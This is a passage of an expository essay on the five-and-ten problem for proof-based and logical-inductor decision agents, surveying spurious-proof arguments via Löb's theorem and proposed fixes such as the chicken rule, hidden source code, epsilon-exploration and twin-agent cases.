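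The agent also gets no warning, because PA proves exactly one value for each action, just as it does for the two bills. If the payoff depended on whether PA is consistent, the agent would fail to find a value, and a designer would at least see that something was wrong.

An agent that reasons in a stronger system, such as PA+1, avoids the problem in this world, because the argument works only if the agent and the world program refer to the same system. But the argument applies again if someone rewrites the world program to refer to PA+1.

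### Agents that only need to reach a goal

Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, explains why one kind of proof-based agent never had the problem. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves a fixed goal G. Such an agent looks for a proof of "A=a → G" and never compares two actions.

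Let the goal be a utility of at least 7. The agent finds the natural proof that taking the $10 achieves the goal. It also looks for a proof of "A=5 → U≥7". If such a proof existed, the agent could take the $5, so the equivalent of line 1 still holds. But taking the $5 yields 5, which makes the sentence false. The equivalent of line 5 therefore fails, Löb's theorem can't be applied, and a sound system contains no such proof. The agent takes the $10. It acts only on implications about the action it takes, and these can't be vacuously true.

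If the $10 branch contains a long computation, the agent needs a longer search to prove that taking the $10 achieves the goal. An agent with a search limit may stop before it finds that proof. It has no proof in favour of the $5 either, so it has no approved action, but it does not act on a spurious proof.

The drawback is that somebody has to set the goal. If the goal is at least 4, either bill meets it and the agent may take the $5 with sound reasoning, while if the goal is at least 12, the agent can take neither. An agent could start with the highest possible goal and lower it step by step, but this is the highest-value-first search, which needs an oracle to determine when to lower the goal.

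Fallenstein notes that realistic agents can seldom find the best action, let alone prove that it is the best. The five-and-ten problem may still arise for agents that only look for something good enough, because many of them would have a fallback action that they take unless they can prove within a time limit that some other action is better. Fallenstein calls these agents "meliorizers".

The spurious proof returns if the agent's fallback is to take the $10. Such an agent uses the one-sided test, like Demski and Garrabrant's agent, so it needs a proof about taking the $10 before it will take the $5. Taking the $5 makes "A=10 → U=1" vacuously true, so line 5 and the rest of the derivation hold again. Slepnev's program Q, which gives an agent a self-fulfilling proof, is also easy to adapt to this agent.

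The agent would be safe from the spurious proof if it compared the $5 with a fixed number, for example by taking the $5 only after proving "A=5 → U>10". It would then have an ordinary goal and would keep the $10. But the number 10 must come from a source other than a proof about what happens if the agent keeps its fallback, and a wrong number could lead the agent to the wrong choice.

### Hiding the agent's program from the proof search

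PA can prove line 1 because the agent's code specifies what the agent does when it finds a proof of P. A reply to *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that line 1 is no longer provable if the proof search doesn't have the agent's code among its axioms. The search may still use the world program, but A then stands for the output of some unknown program that takes one of the two bills.

P is false of some programs, such as one that always takes the $10, so the restricted system can't prove it. It also can't prove "if P has a proof, then A=5". For the program that always takes the $10, that statement amounts to "P has no proof", and a system that proved this would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The restricted system can still prove the two natural implications, so the agent takes the $10. A long computation in the $10 branch doesn't give the $5 an advantage,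 because the restricted system has no spurious proofs of any length. If the search ends before it finds the natural proof for the $10, the agent takes its default action.

The reply describes this as "reintroducing a cartesian barrier", after Descartes' separation of the mind from the physical world. The change removes much of the reason for using proofs. An agent without access to its own code can't prove that a differently written program is equivalent to it, so it takes both boxes in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem.

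*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes leaving the agent's code unchanged but having it compare modified copies of itself. The agent numbers its decisions with a counter. When it reaches a decision, it imagines one copy of itself for each action, identical to the agent except that the copy immediately takes that action at the decision with this number. If the agent can prove that one of these copies has the highest expected utility, it takes that copy's action. Leong replied that this resembled an earlier idea of erasing some information about the agent until several possible agents remain, except that the new proposal does not include the original agent among those considered.

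A later forum proposal turns the same idea into a complete program. It uses a function that takes an agent, a situation and a choice, and returns a new agent that makes this choice in this situation and otherwise behaves like the old one. The world program takes an agent as its input. For the two bills, the procedure is:

1. Construct A₅, the version of the agent that takes the $5 here, and A₁₀, the version that takes the $10.
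2. Search for proofs of "the world pays x to A₅ and y to A₁₀", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
3. If there is a proof with x greater than y, take the $5. Otherwise take the $10.

This is Demski and Garrabrant's agent with a different sentence to prove. A proof that A₅ gets 5 and A₁₀ gets 0 would still make the agent take the $5, so line 1 holds. Line 5 fails, because A₁₀ takes the $10 and gets 10 whatever the agent does. In the world with the long computation, the proof that A₁₀ gets 10 may be very long, but there is no proof that it gets 0. The agent takes the $10 in both worlds.

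The proposal also covers agents that make several choices. In its example, the agent chooses between 5 and 10 twice and wins the corresponding prize only if the two choices match. When the agent considers choosing 10 first, the modified version passes a reference to itself, instead of the original, to the second decision. At the second decision it therefore reasons as an agent that has already chosen 10, and it chooses 10 again. The agent correctly expects to win 10 if it starts with 10 and 5 if it starts with 5.

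The proposer expected all the proofs to be simple because the programs under consideration are practically constant. This is true for one choice but not quite for two. The version that starts with 10 chooses 10 again only if its second search finds no proof in favour of 5. If that search has no limit, PA can't prove that the search finds nothing, because PA would then prove its own consistency. The agent still gets the 10, since it needs a proof only to depart from its default. An agent that needed a proof before making either choice would get stuck.

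A commenter agreed that the method solves the two-bill case but thought it amounted to causal decision theory. Like Pearl's surgery on causal graphs, the method sets the agent's choice by hand and leaves everything else alone. The commenter doubted that it would solve the problems proof-based agents were designed for, such as the absent-minded driver, who can't tell which of two identical junctions he has reached and so makes one decision that takes effect at both. The proposer replied that the method was meant only for very simple decisions that involve proofs about oneself, and that the same construction might work for other decision theories.

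The proposer had already found a case where the method does worse. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's opponent is PrudentBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it and provably defect against a program that always defects. The agent compares a version of itself that always cooperates with one that always defects. PrudentBot defects against both, so the cooperating version gets 0 and the defecting version gets 1. The agent therefore defects and gets 1. A proof-based agent that evaluates its own output instead of a constant replacement could reach mutual cooperation and get 2. The proposer accepts this loss in order to ignore any difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance.

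### The chicken rule without an oracle

Another forum proposal, *A solution to spurious counterfactuals for functional decision theory*, puts a version of the chicken rule into an ordinary program. For each action a in turn:

1. Go through all PA proofs in order of length.
2. If a proof ends in "A≠a", output a at once.
3. If a proof ends in "A=a → U=u", record u, finish checking the proofs of that length, and go on to the next action.

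When every action has a value, the agent outputs the action with the highest value. The method requires a world in which PA proves some value for every action, because otherwise a search would never end.

The agent soon finds the natural proof for each bill. The spurious proof about the $10 has to describe the agent's own search, so it is much longer, and the agent takes the $10. The proposer's main result is about proofs that the agent won't take an action. If the shortest proof of a value for the $5 has n steps, then no proof of "A≠5" has n steps or fewer. Otherwise the agent would find that proof and take the $5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. "A≠5" is true, and PA can prove it by going through the agent's whole run, but every proof of it is too long for the agent to reach. Similarly, AntiBot can't reach a proof that its own search fails.

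In the comments, Nesov pointed out that this was the chicken rule, already in use in 2011. He added that an agent written in provability logic doesn't need the rule, and that the result doesn't need an oracle either if it uses the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The proposer had not known of the earlier work and thought that giving the programs an oracle for questions the formal system can't decide was a bit like cheating.

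The proposer also suggested, mostly as a joke, that people try the rule. You estimate what each of your options would bring, and if you conclude that you would definitely not do one of them, you do it immediately. The proposer advised choosing a list of acceptable options first, since someone who thought "I would never scream in public" would have to scream. This advice makes sense for machines too, because the rule is harmless only as long as the agent never proves a false statement about itself, and an agent that wrongly believed it wouldn't take a harmful action would take it.

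The world with the long computation is a harder test for this agent than for Slepnev's. Suppose that the natural proof for the $10 takes a million steps and that PA has a 10,000-step proof of "A=10 → U=0". If the short proof first establishes "A≠10", the agent finds that proof of "A≠10" earlier and takes the $10, which makes "A≠10" false, so a sound system has no such short proof. But a spurious proof can also apply Löb's theorem directly to the implication, without establishing "A≠10". Ruling that out requires joining the spurious proof to the natural one to prove "A≠10", which takes more than a million steps. The agent stops looking for proofs of "A≠10" after 10,000 steps, once it has a value for the $10. Searching a little further, for instance by 100 steps, as the proposer suggests, doesn't close the gap, because the gap grows with the computation.

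Nobody has shown that such a spurious proof exists. To apply Löb's theorem, PA would have to prove that a proof of "A=10 → U=0" leads the agent to take the $5, which means proving that the agent doesn't find another value for the $10 first. The same difficulty stopped gRR's attempts to mislead an agent that tries short proofs first. The agent may well take the $10 in this world too, but the argument that Slepnev's agent is safe doesn't apply to it.

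## Whether uncertainty or random choice helps

The repairs so far concern an agent that runs exactly as written in a world it knows exactly. A common reply is that no real agent is like this. Even a program that knows its own source code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will execute the code without error, so it should never be certain which bill it will take. If "A=10" always has nonzero probability, perhaps the agent can work out its consequences in the ordinary way. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt this.

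An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the two bills can still have the spurious proof problem within that 95%. Let H be the statement that the hardware works and the bills pay what they should, and let P again be "A=5 → U=5 and A=10 → U=0". The agent looks for proofs of what follows from H and weighs the results by its 95% confidence in H.

1. Suppose "H → P" has a proof. The agent then values the $5 at 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 or more. Even if it assumes that the $10 pays 10 whenever H is false, it values the $10 at only 0.05 × 10 = 0.50. So the program outputs 5.
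2. If H is true, the machine does what the program says, takes the $5 and receives 5. "A=10 → U=0" is then vacuously true, and so is P.
3. A proof of "H → P" would therefore make "H → P" true. By Löb's theorem, "H → P" has a proof.

The agent would have to doubt H by more than a third before its doubt could reverse the choice.

The other reason is that a small chance of acting differently makes the agent's expectations well defined but doesn't make them sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and a damaged agent loses 100 through other mistakes. If the agent goes right, a ray must have struck, so it expects 10 − 100 = −90 from going right. The result is the same however small the chance of a strike, because the calculation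 assumes that the strike has happened. The agent therefore goes left, and damage remains the only way it could go right.

Soares and Fallenstein had used a similar case against evidential decision theory in 2015. Their agent takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it, so if it supposes that it takes that action, it expects to pay a significant sum to have itself reset. They concluded that the zero probabilities are not the underlying problem. Even positive probabilities reflect what could cause the agent to take an action, which may have nothing to do with the action's consequences.

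The error can also make a bad action look good. In *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a professor considers slashing the tires of his own car. He knows he would only do this for a good reason, so he reasons that if he did it, he must have had one, such as desperately needing an excuse to miss an appointment. This makes slashing the tires look wise, though in his actual situation it would only ruin them.

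### Taking the $10 once in a while

An agent can be unsure what it will do without ever doing anything unusual. It can also choose at random with a small probability ε, so that it actually takes each action some of the time. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration.

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas proposed an agent that chooses a probability instead of a bill. The agent takes the $10 with probability q, which can be neither 0 nor 1. The expected payoff is then a linear function of q, running from the value of the $5 to the value of the $10. The agent searches for a proof that the payoff follows a particular line, then picks the q with the highest payoff on that line. Gurkenglas let the probabilities include ε and 1 − ε so that a best q exists.

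Suppose the agent proves the spurious line, on which the $5 is worth 5 and the $10 is worth 0. The best choice on this line is the smallest q, which is ε, with a predicted payoff of 5(1 − ε) = 5 − 5ε. But the agent now takes the $10 with probability ε and receives 10 when it does, so its actual expected payoff is 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. Acting on the spurious belief therefore no longer makes it true, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove it.

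Garrabrant replied that this was a grain of exploration, not uncertainty. He thought uncertainty alone would be worse because the agent would have no justification for it. But an agent that explores with no way to reset will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

Gurkenglas meant ε to be infinitesimal, smaller than any positive real number, so that the agent never takes the unusual action and ε only prevents division by zero. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent a private, endless string of random bits and having it explore only if every bit is 0. If the designer also promises that these bits affect nothing else in the world, the agent can consider what would happen if it explored and took the $10. The designer has then explicitly specified the causal counterfactual, and the agent follows causal decision theory.

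He also asked what it means to prove that the payoff is a particular linear function of q. The agent ends up with a single q, and many lines pass through a single point. If the agent proves that q is ½ and that the payoff is 7.5, has it proved that the payoff is 7.5 for every q?

The question matters even for the two bills. Take ε = 0.01 and suppose that a line counts as correct whenever it gives the right payoff at the q the agent actually chooses:

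| Value of the $5 and the $10 on the line | Best q | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 9.95 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 5.05 |
| about 5.10 and 0 | 0.01 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

The line in the last row gives an absurd value for the $10, but it is self-fulfilling because it also slightly overvalues the $5, which hides the error. An agent built to act on a proof of this line would make the line correct, so Löb's theorem would apply again. The designer can exclude the line by allowing only 0, 5 and 10 as values, or by requiring a proof that it holds for every q. The second requirement means working out what the world would pay other agents in this agent's place, which requires first separating the agent from the world.

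The agent's expected payoff is also not always linear in the probabilities of its choices. In Garrabrant's example, the agent plays matching pennies against a predictor and wins if their coins show the same face. The predictor knows the probability that the agent will choose heads, but not the choice itself. It picks heads if that probability is below ½ and tails otherwise. The agent's chance of winning therefore rises to ½ as its probability of choosing heads increases to ½, then falls as that probability increases further.

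Gurkenglas answered that the agent should treat each probability as a separate option, which leads it to choose ½. Garrabrant agreed with this view of the game but did not think it fixed the proposal. The agent has to find out whether only its action matters or its probability matters too. To do that, it has to work out how far its own reasoning controls the predictor's, which is the question a theory of counterfactuals has to answer.

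### A twin with the same program

Garrabrant then moved the spurious proof out of the agent's reach. The agent and a twin with the same source code each choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. A checker compares their choices and pays both 0 if they differ. Gurkenglas had not specified what the agent does if it proves two different lines, so Garrabrant assumed that it then takes the $5.

1. Both run the same program, so the agent can prove that they choose alike. On this basis the $5 is worth 5 and the $10 is worth 10, and the payoff is 5 + 5q.
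2. Suppose that "both take the $5" has a proof. The agent ignores what this implies about its own choice, because it always allows for a chance of acting otherwise. But it accepts that the twin takes the $5.
3. Given that, taking the $5 pays 5, and taking the $10 triggers the checker and pays 0. So the agent also proves that the payoff is 5 − 5q.
4. With two conflicting lines, the agent falls back on the $5. The twin does the same, which makes "both take the $5" true.
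5. By Löb's theorem, "both take the $5" has a proof.

The agent and its twin each get 5 when each could have had 10. The small element of chance kept the agent from being certain about its own action, but the twin counts as part of the environment, and the agent can be certain about the environment. Garrabrant concluded that the proposal implicitly relies on a boundary between agent and world that could be drawn in the wrong place.

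The result depends on the assumed fallback action. An agent whose fallback is to take the $10 would do well here, but the same action would get it only $5 if the bills were swapped.

In the last reply of the exchange, Gurkenglas answered that the twin's choice is also slightly random. The agent then can't prove what the twin will do or that their choices will match. It can prove only that they match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². If both aim for the $10, each expects 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which is 9.80 for ε = 0.01 and infinitely close to 10 when ε is infinitesimal.

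This answer gives the value of the good outcome but doesn't show that the agent reaches it. Suppose instead that the agent believes its twin aims for the $5. With ε = 0.01, taking the $5 pays 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 on average, while taking the $10 pays 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. The agent therefore aims for the $5, and since its twin reasons the same way, the belief is true. So independent randomization leaves two self-consistent outcomes, and which one the agent proves depends on details of the proof search that the proposal doesn't specify.

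Garrabrant suggested two solutions. The agent could respond to conflicting proofs with an action that exposes the conflict, which is close to the chicken rule and makes the rest of the proposal unnecessary. Or it could use a formal system that cannot prove what the agent does, and the chicken rule seemed to him the place to start here too. He warned that the rule was designed for agents whose theorems include everything that follows from them. A haphazard theorem prover might fail to prove "I take the $5" but still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which is enough to complete the Löbian argument.

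### Replacing copies of the agent at random

The question of whether copies share their randomness had come up in 2011, in the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A reader suggested assuming, only for use in proofs, that every agent has a small probability r of being a different program that acts at random. Instead of proving "A=a → U=u", the agent would try to prove that the probability of U=u given A=a approaches 1 as r approaches 0. A proof that the agent won't take an action would then show only that the action becomes very rare, and the action's consequences would stay well defined.

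Sometimes replacing the agent with a random program works for the two bills. If the agent normally takes the $5, it takes the $10 only when a random program has replaced it, and the bill is still worth $10.

The reader's own example was Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent has proved that it almost certainly takes both boxes, and is calculating the payoff of taking only the second box. It takes one box only if a random program has replaced it and that program chooses one box, which happens with probability r/2. The reader also allowed the world program to fail with probability r, in which case it pays either 0 or 1,000,000 at random.

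- Both programs fail, the agent takes one box and the payoff is 0 with probability r²/4. Dividing by r/2 gives a probability of r/2 that one box pays nothing.
- One box pays 1,000,000 with probability r/2 × (1 − r) + r²/4. Dividing by r/2 gives 1 − r/2.

As r shrinks, the second figure approaches 1. The agent concludes that one box pays 1,000,000 and takes it, despite the proof it started from.

Slepnev pointed out that the world program in Newcomb's problem calls the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. The calculation assumes that a random program replaces both copies or neither. He accepted that the method solves Newcomb's problem under this assumption, but he thought the assumption was too strong and expected the method to fail if each copy were replaced independently.

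He was right about independent replacements. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes and r is 0.01. If a random program replaces the copy that makes the choice and takes one box, the copy that makes the prediction still predicts one box with a probability of only 0.005. Taking one box is then worth 5,000 on average, and taking both is worth 6,000. If the agent normally takes one box, the prediction is almost always favourable, but it is just as likely to be favourable when a random program takes both boxes, so taking both is again worth 1,000 more. The agent takes both boxes for any value of r.

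The reader defended the assumption by arguing that nobody has to build these random programs, so the probabilities can be defined in any way for the proof. But choosing probabilities that replace all copies together still requires finding the copies. The reader hoped to do this by picking out whatever in the world isn't immediately predictable. Slepnev wanted a more precise method, because researchers were still trying to define mathematically what optimising means.

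### Bets on conditions that never come true

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how the same failure occurs in agents that learn probabilities instead of searching for proofs. A logical inductor works like a market. Traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, and the prices serve as probabilities. In each round, an agent takes whichever bill, the $5 or the $10, has the higher expected payoff according to the market.

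Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and spends it all on conditional bets, which the market cancels if their condition turns out false. Its bets keep the expected payoff of taking the $5 at its correct value and hold the expected payoff of taking the $10 below that, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, and the market cancels its bets about the $10, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The other traders may know better, but they don't have enough money to move the price.

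The bad trader's bets on the $10 lose money only in rounds where the agent takes the $10. If the agent explores at random, this happens sometimes, and Garrabrant states that the agent then learns to take the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds. A reader asked whether it would be enough to give some traders the money to keep the probability of every action above ε, without making the agent act on that probability. The answer was that the bad trader would lose nothing, because the agent has to actually take the $10 sometimes, not just be expected to.

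A commenter on the post pointed out that choosing between the two bills doesn't strictly require this fix. An inductor that respects the rules of propositional logic and gives every proved statement probability 1 would choose correctly. The commenter took the problem to illustrate harder ones, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to learn from experience.

In such problems, exploration teaches the agent what happens when it acts unexpectedly. Garrabrant changes the payoffs so that the agent gets a little for taking the $10 and far more if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows as much as the agent does, but can't tell when the agent will explore. Each time the agent explores, the prediction stays the same and the $10 pays more, so the agent learns to take the $10 almost always and loses the large reward. Demski and Garrabrant give the example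 of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft may look profitable because it goes unpredicted or unpunished, but an agent with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

*Predictable Exploration* suggests exploring on a schedule that others can foresee, so that the agent learns what happens when it reliably takes an action. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that can foresee its own exploration may treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a related difficulty with having an early, less informed stage of the inductor decide when to explore. The later stages know that the agent isn't exploring, so they again have to evaluate an action they know it won't take.

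A commenter on that post called exploration a hack and argued that a good theory should need only the uncertainty of an agent that hasn't finished thinking and might still find a good argument for either option. Another reader objected that the standard algorithms for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts rely on exploration. The reply was that those algorithms play many rounds and can use what they learn early in later ones, whereas an agent that chooses between two bills once has no later round.
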